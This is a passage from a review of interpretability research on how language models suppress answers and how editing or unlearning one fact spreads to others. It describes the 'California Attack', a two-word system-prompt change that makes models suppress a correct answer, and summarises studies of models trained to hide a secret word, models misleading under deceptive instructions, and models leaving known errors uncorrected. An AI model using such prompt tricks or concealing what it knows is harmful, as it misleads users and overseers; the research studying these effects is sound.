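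Log-odds allow the effects of components to be compared whatever the starting probability. Suppose a head's output lowers the score of "California" by 3. If the answer's probability starts at 98.2 per cent, it falls to 73.1 per cent, a loss of 25 points. If other components have already reduced it to 1.8 per cent, the same head lowers it to 0.09 per cent, a loss of less than two points. In both cases the log-odds, measured with natural logarithms, fall by exactly 3.

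Wang and colleagues then ranked the components and patched them cumulatively, starting with the strongest suppressors. Patching the top 35 (28 attention heads and seven MLPs) suppressed the correct answer as much as patching all 1,057. The same effect took 36 components in the 13B model and 34 of about 5,200 in the 70B model.

Matching the net effect with 35 components does not mean that only 35 take part. Some heads raise the forbidden answer's score. They rank last and offset part of the suppression, so the net effect that the top 35 match is smaller than the combined effect of all the suppressors. First-order patching also counts the components that write the suppression into the final position, but not the earlier ones that supply the information about which word to suppress. Each of the seven MLPs counts as one component, though it contains about 11,000 neurons.

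In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) found a similar mixture after instructions of the form "do not mention X". They disabled attention heads one at a time and measured how the probability of the forbidden word changed. Typically, 15 to 20 of the more than 1,000 heads accounted for at least 80 per cent of the word's tendency to come back. Yet 26.7 per cent of all heads promoted the word to some degree, and 29.7 per cent suppressed it. Whether the effect counts as localised or distributed therefore depends on whether one wants to explain most of it or all of it.

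### How the suppressing heads differ

The most important heads in Llama-2 attend to the forbidden word in the instruction and lower the score of whatever they attend to. The top ten give the forbidden word 19.64 per cent of their attention on average, compared with 0.86 per cent for the other heads. To test whether the heads lower scores, Wang and colleagues fed each one the vector for a single token and compared the effect on that token's score with the effect on other tokens' scores. The average difference was −1.22 for the top ten heads and +0.12 for the rest.

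These averages hide large differences between heads:

| Model | Head | Rank | Attention to forbidden word | Average effect on the word it reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Layer 18, head 9 | 1st | 57.1% | −2.5 |
| 7B | Layer 31, head 27 | 12th | 0.04% | −0.4 |
| 13B | Layer 34, head 6 | 2nd | 40.2% | −2.5 |
| 13B | Layer 39, head 23 | 3rd | 1.04% | −0.5 |

The first head in the table fits a simple account in which a head attends to the forbidden word and suppresses it. The second head barely attends to the forbidden word, so it must get its information some other way. Another head in the 7B model, in layer 19, attends to the forbidden word more than the second head does and more strongly suppresses what it reads, but it is not among the 35.

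The heads also attend most to the forbidden word when it is the correct answer ("California"), less when it is a related wrong answer ("Florida"), and least when it is unrelated ("floor"). Only the forbidden word changes in the instruction, so the instruction cannot be the heads' only source of information. Earlier layers may have already begun to retrieve "California", which would draw the heads to the same word in the instruction. But the heads might only be responding to how closely the forbidden word is related to the Golden Gate Bridge, which would also explain why they attend more to "Florida" than to "floor".

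Wang and colleagues could not fully explain what determines where even one of these heads attends. The top head showed its full attention only after earlier layers had processed both the forbidden word and the final token. Its attention depended little on which word was forbidden or where that word appeared.

When told not to say the correct answer, the model usually gives the next-ranked answer from a non-competing prompt (one that doesn't forbid the correct answer), skipping near-copies of the correct one. For example, if the top four candidates are "Football", "Futbol", "FOOT" and "Tennis", the model will say "Tennis". This is what we would expect if the model ranks the candidates as usual and the attention heads then suppress the top one and its variants.

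### Suppressing a word nobody forbade

One of the suppressing heads in the 7B model, in layer 27, tends to attend to "California" even when another word is forbidden. Wang and colleagues used this to build the California Attack. They forbade "floor" and asked about the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model answered "California" with a probability of 96.3 per cent. When they added two words to the system prompt, so that it described "an obedient assistant from California", the probability fell to 17.7 per cent and "San Francisco" became the top answer.

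They next restored the outputs of the suppressing components to what they had been without the added words:

| Condition | Probability of "California" |
|---|---|
| "floor" forbidden | 96.3% |
| "from California" added | 17.7% |
| Top suppressing head restored | 37.3% |
| Top three heads restored | 59.9% |
| Top three heads and top four MLPs restored | 94.3% |

The rows in which only heads are restored are the most informative, because these heads normally lower the scores of words, so their restored outputs are unlikely to be supplying the answer. Restoring them returns "California" to first place, which means the rest of the network was still supporting that answer during the attack. The last row is weaker evidence of this, because MLP outputs from the earlier run may carry some of the answer.

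The same two words worked on the 13B model, whose top response changed from "California" to "Sure thing!". Describing the assistant as working "to Trump" similarly disrupted a question about the 45th president. Wang and colleagues found no such attack on the 70B model, but they had studied attention patterns closely only in the 7B model. In the smaller models, at least, the instruction "do not say floor" activates a set of rough heuristics that can suppress any prominent word in the prompt, not just "floor".

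### Promoting every answer, then removing some

A model listing several correct answers also has to hold back those it has already given. Asked for three Chinese cities, it must not output "Beijing" twice. It could avoid repeating a city by retrieving a different one each time, or by retrieving them all and removing those it has already given.

*Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (Yan and Jia, 2025) found the second pattern in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which have 32 layers each. Yan and Jia asked the models for three cities in a country, songs by an artist or films with an actor, and translated the output of each attention and MLP layer into scores for the possible answers. In the middle layers, attention copied information about the subject to the final position. From those layers on, the MLPs raised the scores of all three answers, including any the model had already given.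 From about layer 28, attention lowered the scores of the earlier answers, and the MLPs reinforced this.

To see what the MLPs were using, Yan and Jia blocked the final token's attention to the earlier answers. The late MLPs then suppressed those answers less, so this suppression depends on attention to them. The MLPs also promoted the remaining answers less. Attending to "Beijing" in the list therefore helps the model both avoid repeating it and find "Shanghai".

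The study covers only lists in which all three answers were correct. This was true of about 70 per cent of countries but only 10 to 15 per cent of artists and actors, so the pattern may not hold for less familiar facts. Yan and Jia acknowledge that they cannot tell whether a late MLP retrieves an answer from its weights or amplifies one already in the residual stream. They report that heads that often promote answers tend to suppress them often too, and suggest that the two functions may not be independent. But they counted a head as promoting or suppressing whenever its effect on one of four words stood out from its layer's average, so a head with large outputs would easily count as doing both.

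In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) looked for the same rise and fall in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when it was explicitly told not to use the expected word. The 2,500 prompts had one-word answers, and a fifth of them were factual. When the model complied, the forbidden word's probability, read from each layer in turn, rose until about layer 25 of 28 and then fell. When the model used the word anyway, the probability kept rising.

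The last MLP raised the forbidden word's score even when the model succeeded in not saying it. On prompts where the model strongly favoured that word, the MLP added 9.7 to its score in the successes and 12.4 in the failures. Attention in the same layer subtracted 1.2 in the successes and 0.8 in the failures. The model seems to have computed the answer in both cases, and whether it says the word depends on how much late components raise or lower its score.

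Rana also copied the residual stream at the final position from a run without the instruction into a run with it. In the successful cases, copying at layer 24 or 25 raised the forbidden word's probability by at most 0.07, because the remaining layers could still attend to the instruction earlier in the prompt and suppress the word again. Copying at layer 26 raised it by 0.24. The gain of 0.38 at the last layer is guaranteed, since no layers remain to change the result. Most of the suppression therefore happens in the last few layers.

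The model often used the forbidden word anyway, in 5 per cent of samples when the word's normal probability was below 0.2 and in 44 per cent when it was at least 0.8. The instruction had raised the word's probability in 27 per cent of prompts where the model's most likely response broke the rule, and in 13 per cent of those where it obeyed. Naming a word can therefore make it more likely, but this does not explain most failures.

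### When the question itself is negative

A model can also avoid an answer without first retrieving and then suppressing it. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". Across eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the model still gave the original answer in 37 to 71 per cent of the cases where it had known it. As with Rana's prompts, this happened more often when the model was more confident of the original answer.

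When Gemma 3 12B succeeded in avoiding the answer, it retrieved that answer more weakly. In these cases, one head in layer 31 gave 36.3 per cent of its attention to words such as "Spain" when the question was positive and 8.6 per cent when it was negative. In the failures, its attention fell only from 38.1 to 17.2 per cent. Other heads raised the scores of cities in general, and some MLP neurons promoted a default alternative, such as "Paris". These neurons promoted much the same candidates whatever the correct answer was, so the model was especially likely to fail when its default was the answer it had to avoid.

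Yoon and colleagues then calculated the average change that negation causes in the residual stream at the final token. Subtracting this change around layer 25 restored the original answer in up to 48.6 per cent of cases. A single direction can therefore suppress a fact that the model can still retrieve.

These results differ from the forbidden-fact results partly because of the prompts. An instruction not to say "Madrid" contains the word "Madrid", so an attention head that suppresses whatever it attends to can attend to that word and suppress it. The negative question never mentions Madrid, so the model has to avoid it in some other way. The studies also used different models, so the wording may not be the whole explanation.

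### Whether a forbidden word stays readable

Researchers have also tried to read forbidden words from a model's activations. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) trained linear classifiers to detect 17 concepts, such as knives and white bears, in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model tasks such as describing an arctic environment, and either told it to include the concept, told it to avoid the concept, or didn't mention the concept. They discarded any response that ignored the instruction to avoid the concept.

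With activations averaged over all token positions, the classifiers' score in layer 1 was 0.79 with the ban, 0.76 with the instruction to include the concept and 0.16 with neither. The high score with the ban is unsurprising, because the banned word is in the prompt and a classifier that reads all positions in the first layers is almost certain to detect it. At the last token alone, the ban still raised the score in layer 3, from 0.39 to 0.67, but the difference shrank in deeper layers, whereas the score stayed high when the instruction was to include the concept.

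As a control, Ramnauth and Scassellati described the concept without naming it, for example as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". The classifiers could still detect the concept, and the same was true in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. So the classifiers do not depend on the word itself, though they could still be detecting the description. Ramnauth and Scassellati note that their evidence is correlational and does not show what role the detected information plays. The evidence also concerns concepts that the prompt supplies, whereas a forbidden fact has to come from the model's weights.

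*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related test in which Claude models were told to copy a sentence without thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Most of the models still represented the word more strongly than control words, though less strongly than when told to think about it. In the Claude 3 models, this representation persisted into the final layer. In Claude Opus 4.1, it had faded to the control level by then, so a word can be detectable in a network's middle layers and have almost no effect on the output.

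A better test would hide a word that is not in the prompt. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test, using 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the training text nor the prompts, so each model had to infer it from the hints it learned to give. None of the models revealed its word when asked directly. The researchers then translated the activations in layer 32 into vocabulary tokens while the models wrote their hints. The secret word was among the top five candidates in at least one of ten responses for 75 per cent of the models, and the rate for single responses was 35 per cent.

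The secret word is therefore often present in a form close to the model's output vocabulary, although the model never says it. But these models need the word to produce good hints, while a model that has to avoid "Dublin" can simply say anything else. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), classifiers trained on similar models identified the hidden word almost perfectly, even when the models were working on unrelated tasks. The paper treats this as a lasting trace of the training, not as proof that the model was using the word at the time.

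### Errors that a model can detect but does not correct

A prompt can stop a model from stating a fact without forbidding any word. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 300 requests that each contain a factual error. One asks for a summary of the speech in which Einstein accepted a Nobel Prize for the theory of relativity, though his prize was mainly for explaining the photoelectric effect. Each model received every request first alone and then as part of a routine task. GPT-5.1, OpenAI's flagship in late 2025, corrected 96.3 per cent of the errors when the requests came alone and 10.0 per cent when they were part of a task. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 99.0 and 68.3 per cent. Depending on the model, between 19 and 90 per cent of the errors it had corrected in isolation went uncorrected in the task.

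The task descriptions discouraged unrequested comments, so some of this is the models following instructions. Chen and colleagues also used up to ten versions of each task, and the median number of tries before a model let an error pass ranged from one to four, so a single ordinary request might produce lower rates.

One argument that the models still register the error rests on 134 requests that Qwen3.5-9B corrected only in isolation. At the tokens of the false claim, the activations with and without isolation had a cosine similarity above 0.99 in every layer, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. Surprisal, which measures how unlikely the model rated those tokens, had a correlation of 0.96 between the two conditions. But the tokens were identical, which would make both numbers high even if the model had not registered the error. An unusual name also has high surprisal in a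 true sentence. Comparing each false claim with a corrected version would show whether the activations reflect the error or only the wording.

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) makes a stronger argument for a simpler task, in which models label statements true or false. Its linear classifiers could predict the label from the middle layers even when the prompt told the model to deceive. Because there are only two labels, a model that reliably picks the wrong one must be using information about the right one. The paper infers that deception changes the choice of output late in the network without erasing the fact, but acknowledges that its classifiers cannot prove this.

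The best evidence from Chen and colleagues is an intervention. They averaged the difference between Qwen's activations when it corrected an error and when it let the same error pass, then added this direction in a middle layer while the model worked on the task. The correction rate rose from 0 to 58.2 per cent. In a smaller comparison, the learned direction restored 50 per cent of corrections and a random one 10 per cent. They used the same direction for every request, so it could not contain the correct facts about Einstein and hundreds of other subjects, and the model must have supplied them from its own weights. The intervention also lowered Qwen's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning from 77.6 to 61.0 per cent.

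## How suppressing one answer changes the answers to other prompts

Steering Qwen to correct more errors also made it worse at other tasks, and suppressing an answer can have side effects too. Lowering the probability of "Dublin" after "The capital of Ireland is" may also change the model's answers about Ireland's currency or the capital of France. These side effects could help show how the model stores facts, since facts that share weights should be hard to change separately. To interpret them, we need to know how much a given intervention is likely to change other answers.

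### Wanted changes and damage

| Prompt | Connection to the suppressed fact | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland's seat of government is the city of | Paraphrase | Yes |
| The River Shannon flows through a country whose capital is | Implication | Yes |
| The currency of Ireland is | Same subject | No |
| The capital of France is | Same relation | No |
| The Guinness brewery is in the city of | Same answer | No |
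| Water is made of hydrogen and | None | No |

Deleting a fact from a language model also requires blocking its paraphrases and implications, because they reveal the answer. Any change to the model's other answers is damage.

Most benchmarks in this area test edits, which replace one answer with another, so the model should also update whatever follows from the new answer. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced the best-known benchmark, RippleEdits, and found that prominent editing methods often fail to make these updates. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) lists the six tests in RippleEdits. Four cover changes that should follow from an edit: logical generalisation, subject aliasing (using another name for the subject) and two kinds of compositionality, which combine the edited fact with a second one. The other two, preservation and relation specificity,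 check that neighbouring facts do not change. Models did worst on compositionality.

A change to a neighbouring fact is not always damage. A model that had never read that Dublin is Ireland's capital might also be less sure where the Irish parliament meets. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, therefore compare an altered model with one retrained from scratch without the deleted examples, and count as damage only the losses that the retrained model does not share. This is a fairer standard, but retraining a large language model for every deleted fact would be far too expensive.

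### The first-order rule

For small changes to the weights, gradients predict how far suppression will spread. Let g_a be the gradient of the log-probability of answer a with respect to all the model's weights, and g_b the same gradient for answer b on another prompt. To suppress a, we subtract ηg_a from the weights, where η is the step size. The log-probability of b then changes by roughly the inner product of its own gradient with the change in the weights:

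change in log P(b) ≈ −η (g_a · g_b)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, suppressing a also suppresses b. If they are at right angles, the probability of b does not change, and if they point in opposite directions, b becomes more likely.

For one linear layer and one token, each gradient is an outer product of an error signal δ and an input x. The inner product of two such matrices is the sum over all entries of δ_a,i x_a,j δ_b,i x_b,j, which separates into two factors:

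change in log P(b) ≈ −η (x_a · x_b)(δ_a · δ_b)

The first factor measures how similar the layer's inputs are for the two prompts. The second measures whether the two answers need the same change in the layer's output. For a whole model, we add up the products of these two factors over every layer and every pair of tokens, one from each prompt.

Suppose all the vectors have length 1 and η is 2. The log-probability of "Dublin" on the original prompt then falls by 2 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Each nat of decrease divides the probability by about 2.7. The overlaps in this table are invented, and every answer starts with a probability of 80 per cent.

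| Prompt | Overlap of inputs | Overlap of error signals | Change (nats) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Ireland is | 1 | 1 | −2.00 | 11% |
| Ireland's seat of government is the city of | 0.9 | 0.8 | −1.44 | 19% |
| The currency of Ireland is | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.18 | 67% |
| The Guinness brewery is in the city of | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.32 | 58% |
| The capital of France is | 0.3 | −0.2 | +0.12 | 90% |

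The paraphrase and the question about currency both mention Ireland, so they have the same input overlap. Only the error signals keep the currency answer from being suppressed. The answer "Paris" becomes more likely because raising "Paris" at a competitor's expense partly means lowering "Dublin", so the two error signals somewhat oppose each other.

*What Will My Model Forget?* (2024) starts from a similar one-step derivation to forecast which earlier examples a model will get wrong after an update. In one case, training on an example noticeably changed the scores of tokens such as "not" on that example, although their probabilities stayed close to zero. The derivation links such changes to score changes on other examples, so an experimenter who records only probabilities could miss part of the update's effect on those examples.

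### Where the rule fails

The rule assumes that log-probability changes linearly with the size of the step, and a step that lowers the target's log-probability by 2 nats is already large enough to make that assumption inaccurate. For example, if "Paris" had started at 95 per cent, a gain of 0.12 nats would have taken it to 107 per cent, which is impossible. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a version of the rule that Ren and Sutherland derived in 2024, in which the remaining error is on the order of η², where η is the step size. Halving the step therefore cuts the error to about a quarter, but it also halves the suppression.

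Repeating small steps doesn't solve the problem, because the gradients change from step to step. When an answer has probability p, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to its own score is 1 − p. This is 0.16 for an answer at 84 per cent and 0.96 for one at 4 per cent. Gradient ascent, which suppresses a text by training the model to have a higher loss on it, therefore applies a larger gradient to the answer's score as the answer becomes less likely.

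Training a model against an answer that is already unlikely can also make other unlikely answers less likely. Suppose a model gives "Dublin" 84 per cent, "Cork" 11 and "London" 4, and is trained against "London" with one step of size 1 in the output layer, where the input to that layer has length 1. The score of "London" falls by 0.96, while each of the other scores rises by that answer's own probability. "Dublin" goes up to 93 per cent, but "Cork" drops to 6, although the training step did not target it. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect, because probability moves from unlikely answers to likely ones. Other prompts that give the output layer a similar input undergo part of the same change.

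Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested how accurate a first-order account is. They trained models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on new facts and tracked older facts that the models were supposed to keep. For each older fact, they recorded the margin, which is the gap in log-probability between the right answer and its strongest competitor. They changed the weights slightly in eight directions, measured how each margin responded, and used the responses to predict the effects of other small changes. The predictions had correlations of 0.974 to 0.998 with the actual effects.

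Yet five predictions about which facts the models would forget, all based on these measurements, failed. Making Qwen3-0.6B forget a single fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than the largest one for which the researchers had checked their predictions. The responses also grew in proportion to the weight change throughout training under plain gradient descent, but only for about the first ten steps under Adam, an optimiser that rescales the update for each weight.

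Su and Zhang could still put an upper limit on the probability of forgetting for some facts. A version of their limit that ignored changes in the responses during training failed in 14 of 112 conditions. It failed on 34 facts, and the responses for all of them had changed by at least as much as their margin could safely fall. A stricter version that allowed for such changes held in every condition but covered fewer facts. These experiments trained models on new facts and did not suppress old ones, but the same difficulty should affect any suppression strong enough to remove an answer.

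### Does gradient similarity predict spread?

*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) tested the idea on edits. For each edited fact and each related fact from RippleEdits, it computed the cosine similarity of their gradients, which it calls GradSim:

GradSim = (g_a · g_b) / (|g_a| |g_b|)

GradSim is the inner product from the first-order rule, divided by the lengths of the two gradients. The study edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B with rank-one editing and with MEMIT, a related method that changes several layers. GradSim had a correlation of between 0.50 and 0.80 with how much each edit raised the log-probability of the right answer to the related question.

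That is a respectable result, given that neither editing method simply takes a step along the gradient. It is also fragile, because the correlation was close to zero in three of four comparisons when the study measured the gain in relative rather than absolute terms. GradSim can roughly predict which log-probabilities will move, but that is different from predicting which answers the model will give.

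High gradient similarity between two prompts predicts that an edit to one will spread to the other, even when the spread is harmful, as it is with negation. An edited model often gives the new answer even when the question contains "not". The paper's abstract attributes its failure cases to low gradient similarity, but its results for negation show high similarity. We would expect this from the first-order rule, because "The capital of Ireland is" and "The capital of Ireland is not" are nearly the same input, and making the same word more likely after each requires nearly the same change.

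The failures across languages had the opposite cause. An edit made in one language often did not carry over to the same question in another, and the gradients for the two versions had a similarity near zero. GradSim cannot establish that the model stores the fact separately for each language. If two gradients share a component that accounts for 5 per cent of each one's squared length, and are otherwise at right angles, their cosine similarity is only 0.05, even if that component covers every weight that holds the fact. The rest of each gradient may come from layers that process the words of each language.

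Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, retested GradSim on a wider range of facts, including many with no obvious connection to the edit. They used 1,000 pairs of facts for each of three models, GPT2-XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, with five editing methods. The rank correlation between GradSim and the size of the spread ranged from 0.31 to 0.69, with the lowest figures for Llama 3. The cosine similarity between residual stream vectors, taken at the last token of each subject in a single middle layer, is a simpler measure and correlated more strongly with spread, at 0.70 to 0.92.

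Activation similarity has an advantage in this comparison because the editing methods change MLP weights that act on the subject. An edit's effect on another prompt therefore depends largely on how much the two prompts' inputs to those weights overlap at the subject. Baser and colleagues also chose pairs that covered a broad range of spread, which tends to produce higher correlations than a random sample would. Their measures of spread ignore direction, so a fact that became more likely counts the same as one that became less likely. The result shows where these editors cause disturbance, but it provides less evidence about suppression by other means and very little about whether a disturbance is wanted.

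### Spread from erased knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues tested how erasing a whole relation in BERT affects other prompts. For each of four relations, they identified the knowledge neurons for all its facts and kept the 20 that appeared most often. They then set these neurons' output weights to zero. They report the results as perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative natural log of the probability that the model gives the right answer. A perplexity of 28 means that the model does about as well as if it were choosing among 28 equally likely words.

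| Erased relation | Its perplexity, before and after | Other relations, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 (+106.6%) | 120.3 → 121.6 (+1.1%) |
| Citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 (+36.7%) | 143.6 → 149.5 (+4.2%) |
| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 (+128.2%) | 120.1 → 125.3 (+4.3%) |
| Work location | 58.0 → 140.0 (+141.2%) | 138.0 → 151.9 (+10.1%) |

The logarithm of each ratio gives the loss in nats, which makes the rows easier to compare. Erasing place of birth caused a loss of 0.73 nats in that relation and 0.01 in the others, so the spread to other relations was about 1.5 per cent of the intended effect. For work location it was 11 per cent. Although its percentages in the table look mild, citizenship had the widest spread by this measure, at 13 per cent, because the erasure had little effect on citizenship itself.

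BERT predicted some of these facts poorly even before suppression. Its perplexity of 1,450 on birthplaces corresponds to a typical probability of 0.07 per cent for the right answer, so doubling the perplexity mostly made poor predictions worse. The citizenship and work location results are more informative because BERT initially gave the right answers more probability. Dai and colleagues report no comparison with 20 random neurons for this experiment.

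Suppressing one relation's answers had little effect on other relations, which fits the small overlap between their knowledge neurons. Each fact has about four such neurons. On average, two facts share 1.23 of them if they have the same relation and 0.09 if they do not. If every neuron mattered equally, zeroing one fact's neurons would remove about 30 per cent of the neurons behind another fact with the same relation, but only 2 per cent for a different relation. The erasure experiment could not test the 30 per cent figure because it selected neurons that a relation's facts have in common, and so was bound to affect the whole relation. It does not show whether one can suppress one person's birthplace without changing the answers for other people.

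Overlap also predicts damage imperfectly. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched Llama-2 for units that were active for one relation and inactive for eleven others. In the 7B model, they zeroed the top 3,000 of the 835,584 values that the MLPs compute at each token. Accuracy fell for most relations, even on 50 held-out facts that shared no subjects or answers with the facts used in the search. Zeroing 3,000 random units made little difference.

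The effects on other relations were uneven. Suppressing the units for which sport a person plays badly damaged answers about playing positions, but suppressing the units for positions did not badly damage answers about sports. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model has to determine the sport before the position. Answers about a landmark's continent depended on the units for a star's constellation. In the 7B model, answers about people's mothers improved when the researchers suppressed the units for any of five other relations. Some relations shared many units but hardly interfered with each other, so the number of shared units does not predict the size or direction of the effect.

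### Damage to neighbouring facts

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, used the RippleEdits benchmark to measure wanted changes separately from damage. Averaged across five editing methods on GPT-J, edits changed 62.5 per cent of the dependent facts that should have changed and disturbed 64.7 per cent of the neighbouring facts that should have stayed the same.

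Huang and colleagues also grouped the edits by how similar the inputs to the edited layer were. Edits did more damage to facts meant to stay the same when the inputs for those facts resembled those of the edited fact. For facts meant to change, moderate similarity helped, but very high similarity could hurt when the neighbours needed different new answers, because the layer then has to produce different outputs from almost the same input. These patterns are correlations across naturally occurring facts, and Huang and colleagues do not treat them as causal laws.

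In *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing* (2025), Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues had more control over what their models learned because they invented the facts, using 200 entities and 50 relations. They trained small GPT-2-style models with 6, 12 or 24 layers on three-token statements, each made up of a subject, a relation and an answer. The models learned about 99 per cent of the facts. After a rank-one edit to one fact, the models retained at least 99 per cent of the facts with the same relation, but only 17 to 57 per cent of the other facts about the same subject, depending on the model.

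The order of the tokens explains much of this difference. The edit acts at the subject, before the model has read the relation, so the edited layer receives the same input whatever the question. The input overlap with every other fact about that subject is therefore 1, and only later layers can limit the damage. In one 24-layer model, the edit carried over to 17 per cent of paraphrases of the relation, while the model lost nearly two thirds of its other facts about the subject. In one 12-layer model, Takahashi and colleagues also found that the edit mostly pushed the model towards some third answer rather than the new one. The original answer still outranked the new one for 82 per cent of the subject's other facts, but it remained the top answer for only 25 per cent.

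*Neighboring Perturbations of Knowledge Editing on Large Language Models* (2024) found that editing can damage even other answers to the same question. Its benchmark, PEAK, adds a new correct answer to a question that already has several and measures the effect on the existing ones. All the editing methods in the study disturbed them.

Unlearning methods, which train a model to lose a topic or a set of facts, produce a similar pattern on a larger scale. For *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) generated 352,961 multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia topics at increasing distances from 584 topics related to biological weapons. They tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. Accuracy fell most on topics near the target and less on distant ones, though two methods caused steep losses at every distance. The models also did much worse on the original test questions than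 on new questions about the same topics, which suggests that the methods suppressed particular wordings more than the underlying knowledge. In terms of the table of Irish prompts, the suppression spread too little to paraphrases and too much to neighbours.

RippleBench measures distance with a separate model that compares Wikipedia articles. Studies that measure distance inside the altered model find the same decline. *GONE* (2026) sorted retained facts by how similar their activations were to those of the deleted facts, and found a gap of 10 per cent in the answers' probability between the most and least similar quarters. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that the retained texts closest to the deleted ones lose the most.

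Dolgova and Stich prove a precise version of this for gradient ascent in linear regression. Deleting an example with input x_f adds squared error on a retained example with input x_q, and to leading order the added error is proportional to (x_q · x_f)². An overlap of 0.9 therefore adds nine times as much error as an overlap of 0.3. They confirmed the general pattern in image classifiers, where deleting the digit 9 did the most harm to the digits that the network represents most like 9. They did not test language models.

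Connections between facts can make them easier to recall but also easier to lose during unlearning. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) scored facts by how strongly they were connected to others. Before unlearning, well-connected facts were easier to recall, with average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After a form of gradient ascent, they were less likely to survive, with correlations of −0.14 to −0.25. The correlation changed from positive to negative in all eight combinations of model and subject area, though correlations of this size leave most of the variation unexplained. The paper's explanation is that gradient ascent on many facts repeatedly changes the weights they share. Training the model on substitute answers instead weakened the positive correlation but did not reverse it.

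### Vectors that act on every prompt

Suppression through activations can spread further than suppression through weights. A steering vector is a vector that an experimenter adds to the residual stream on every prompt, so the input overlap drops out of the first-order rule and only the overlap of the error signals remains. In the Irish example, adding −2δ_a to the layer's output still lowers "Dublin" by 2 nats on the original prompt, but the answer about the Guinness brewery now falls by 1.6 nats instead of 0.32.

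*One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (2026) uses this kind of spread to make models that answer questions about images less likely to describe things the images do not contain. The method selects one example about which the model is uncertain, optimises a vector on it, and adds that vector at every image token in one layer. This vector reduced false descriptions of images not used in the optimisation.

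One example cannot supply the facts about all those other images, so the vector must change something more general, perhaps how much the model relies on visual input. A suppression vector fitted to a single factual prompt could work in the same way, by making the model less likely to name any city. In that case, its effect on "Paris" would not show whether the model stores the two capitals together.

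### Shared storage or shared machinery

Weight changes can mislead in the same way, because suppressing one answer can affect many others even when each is stored locally. A network might store each capital in its own neuron but also need a shared neuron that fires whenever a prompt asks for a capital. A gradient step that makes "Dublin" less likely would weaken both the Irish neuron and the shared one, so "Paris" and "Madrid" would become less likely too.

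Distributed storage can also produce very little spread, because spread depends on how much the patterns for different facts overlap rather than on how many neurons each pattern uses. If each fact is a random direction across 10,000 neurons, two facts typically overlap by about 0.01. With the unit vectors used above, lowering one answer by 2 nats would change another by no more than about 0.02 nats, even though every neuron takes part in both facts.

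In practice, an intervention mostly affects other prompts that share whatever is represented at the site it changes. Rank-one edits at the subject damaged other facts about that subject and left the relation almost untouched. Zeroing relation units in Llama-2 damaged facts that shared only the relation. Suppressing a single entity cell in Qwen2.5-7B disrupted recall of many facts about Obama, so an intervention at a very small site can affect many facts about one subject. In the California example, heads that normally suppress a forbidden word also suppressed a word that was not forbidden, without any change to the weights.

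The Llama-2 result is probably the clearest case of shared machinery, since the affected facts had no entities in common, but it does not rule out overlapping storage. A model could store facts about chief executives as similar patterns because they share a relation, and the same units would then belong to both the machinery and the store. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) takes a similar view, arguing that correlations between internal representations are the main source of spread and that other forms of spread derive from them.

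In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested the role of shared structure by varying it across six small language models, each with 254 million parameters, trained on the same Wikipedia text. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. For a share of training that ranged from 0 to 100 per cent across the models, biology articles could update only the reserved weights, and the model had to process a sample of other articles without using those weights. The larger this share, the more distinct the model's representations of biology were from those of other subjects.

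The researchers then used three methods to make each model forget biology. They compared the damage to other knowledge once each model's loss on biology had risen by the same amount. Two of the methods did about four times as much damage to the ordinary model as to the most separated models. The third did 1.3 times as much, a difference within the margin of error.

This experiment is the best evidence that shared structure causes damage, because the data and the unlearning methods stayed the same. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training could have changed other properties of the models. One is localisation, since the procedure confines the biology learned through it to a small set of weights as well as separating it from everything else. The experiment also concerns a whole field of knowledge rather than individual facts. Two facts about Ireland may share far more structure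 than biology and history do, however a model is trained.

Comparisons between models give another reason to doubt that the spread of damage shows how a model stores facts. Rinberg and colleagues repeated their tests on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. The curves of damage against distance were nearly identical to those for Llama 3, but they differed much more between unlearning methods. The similarity between models could still reflect storage, because models that learned from similar text may well store biology in similar ways. But if the curves mainly reflected storage, eight methods applied to the same model should have produced more similar results.

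## Whether locating a fact shows where to edit or erase it

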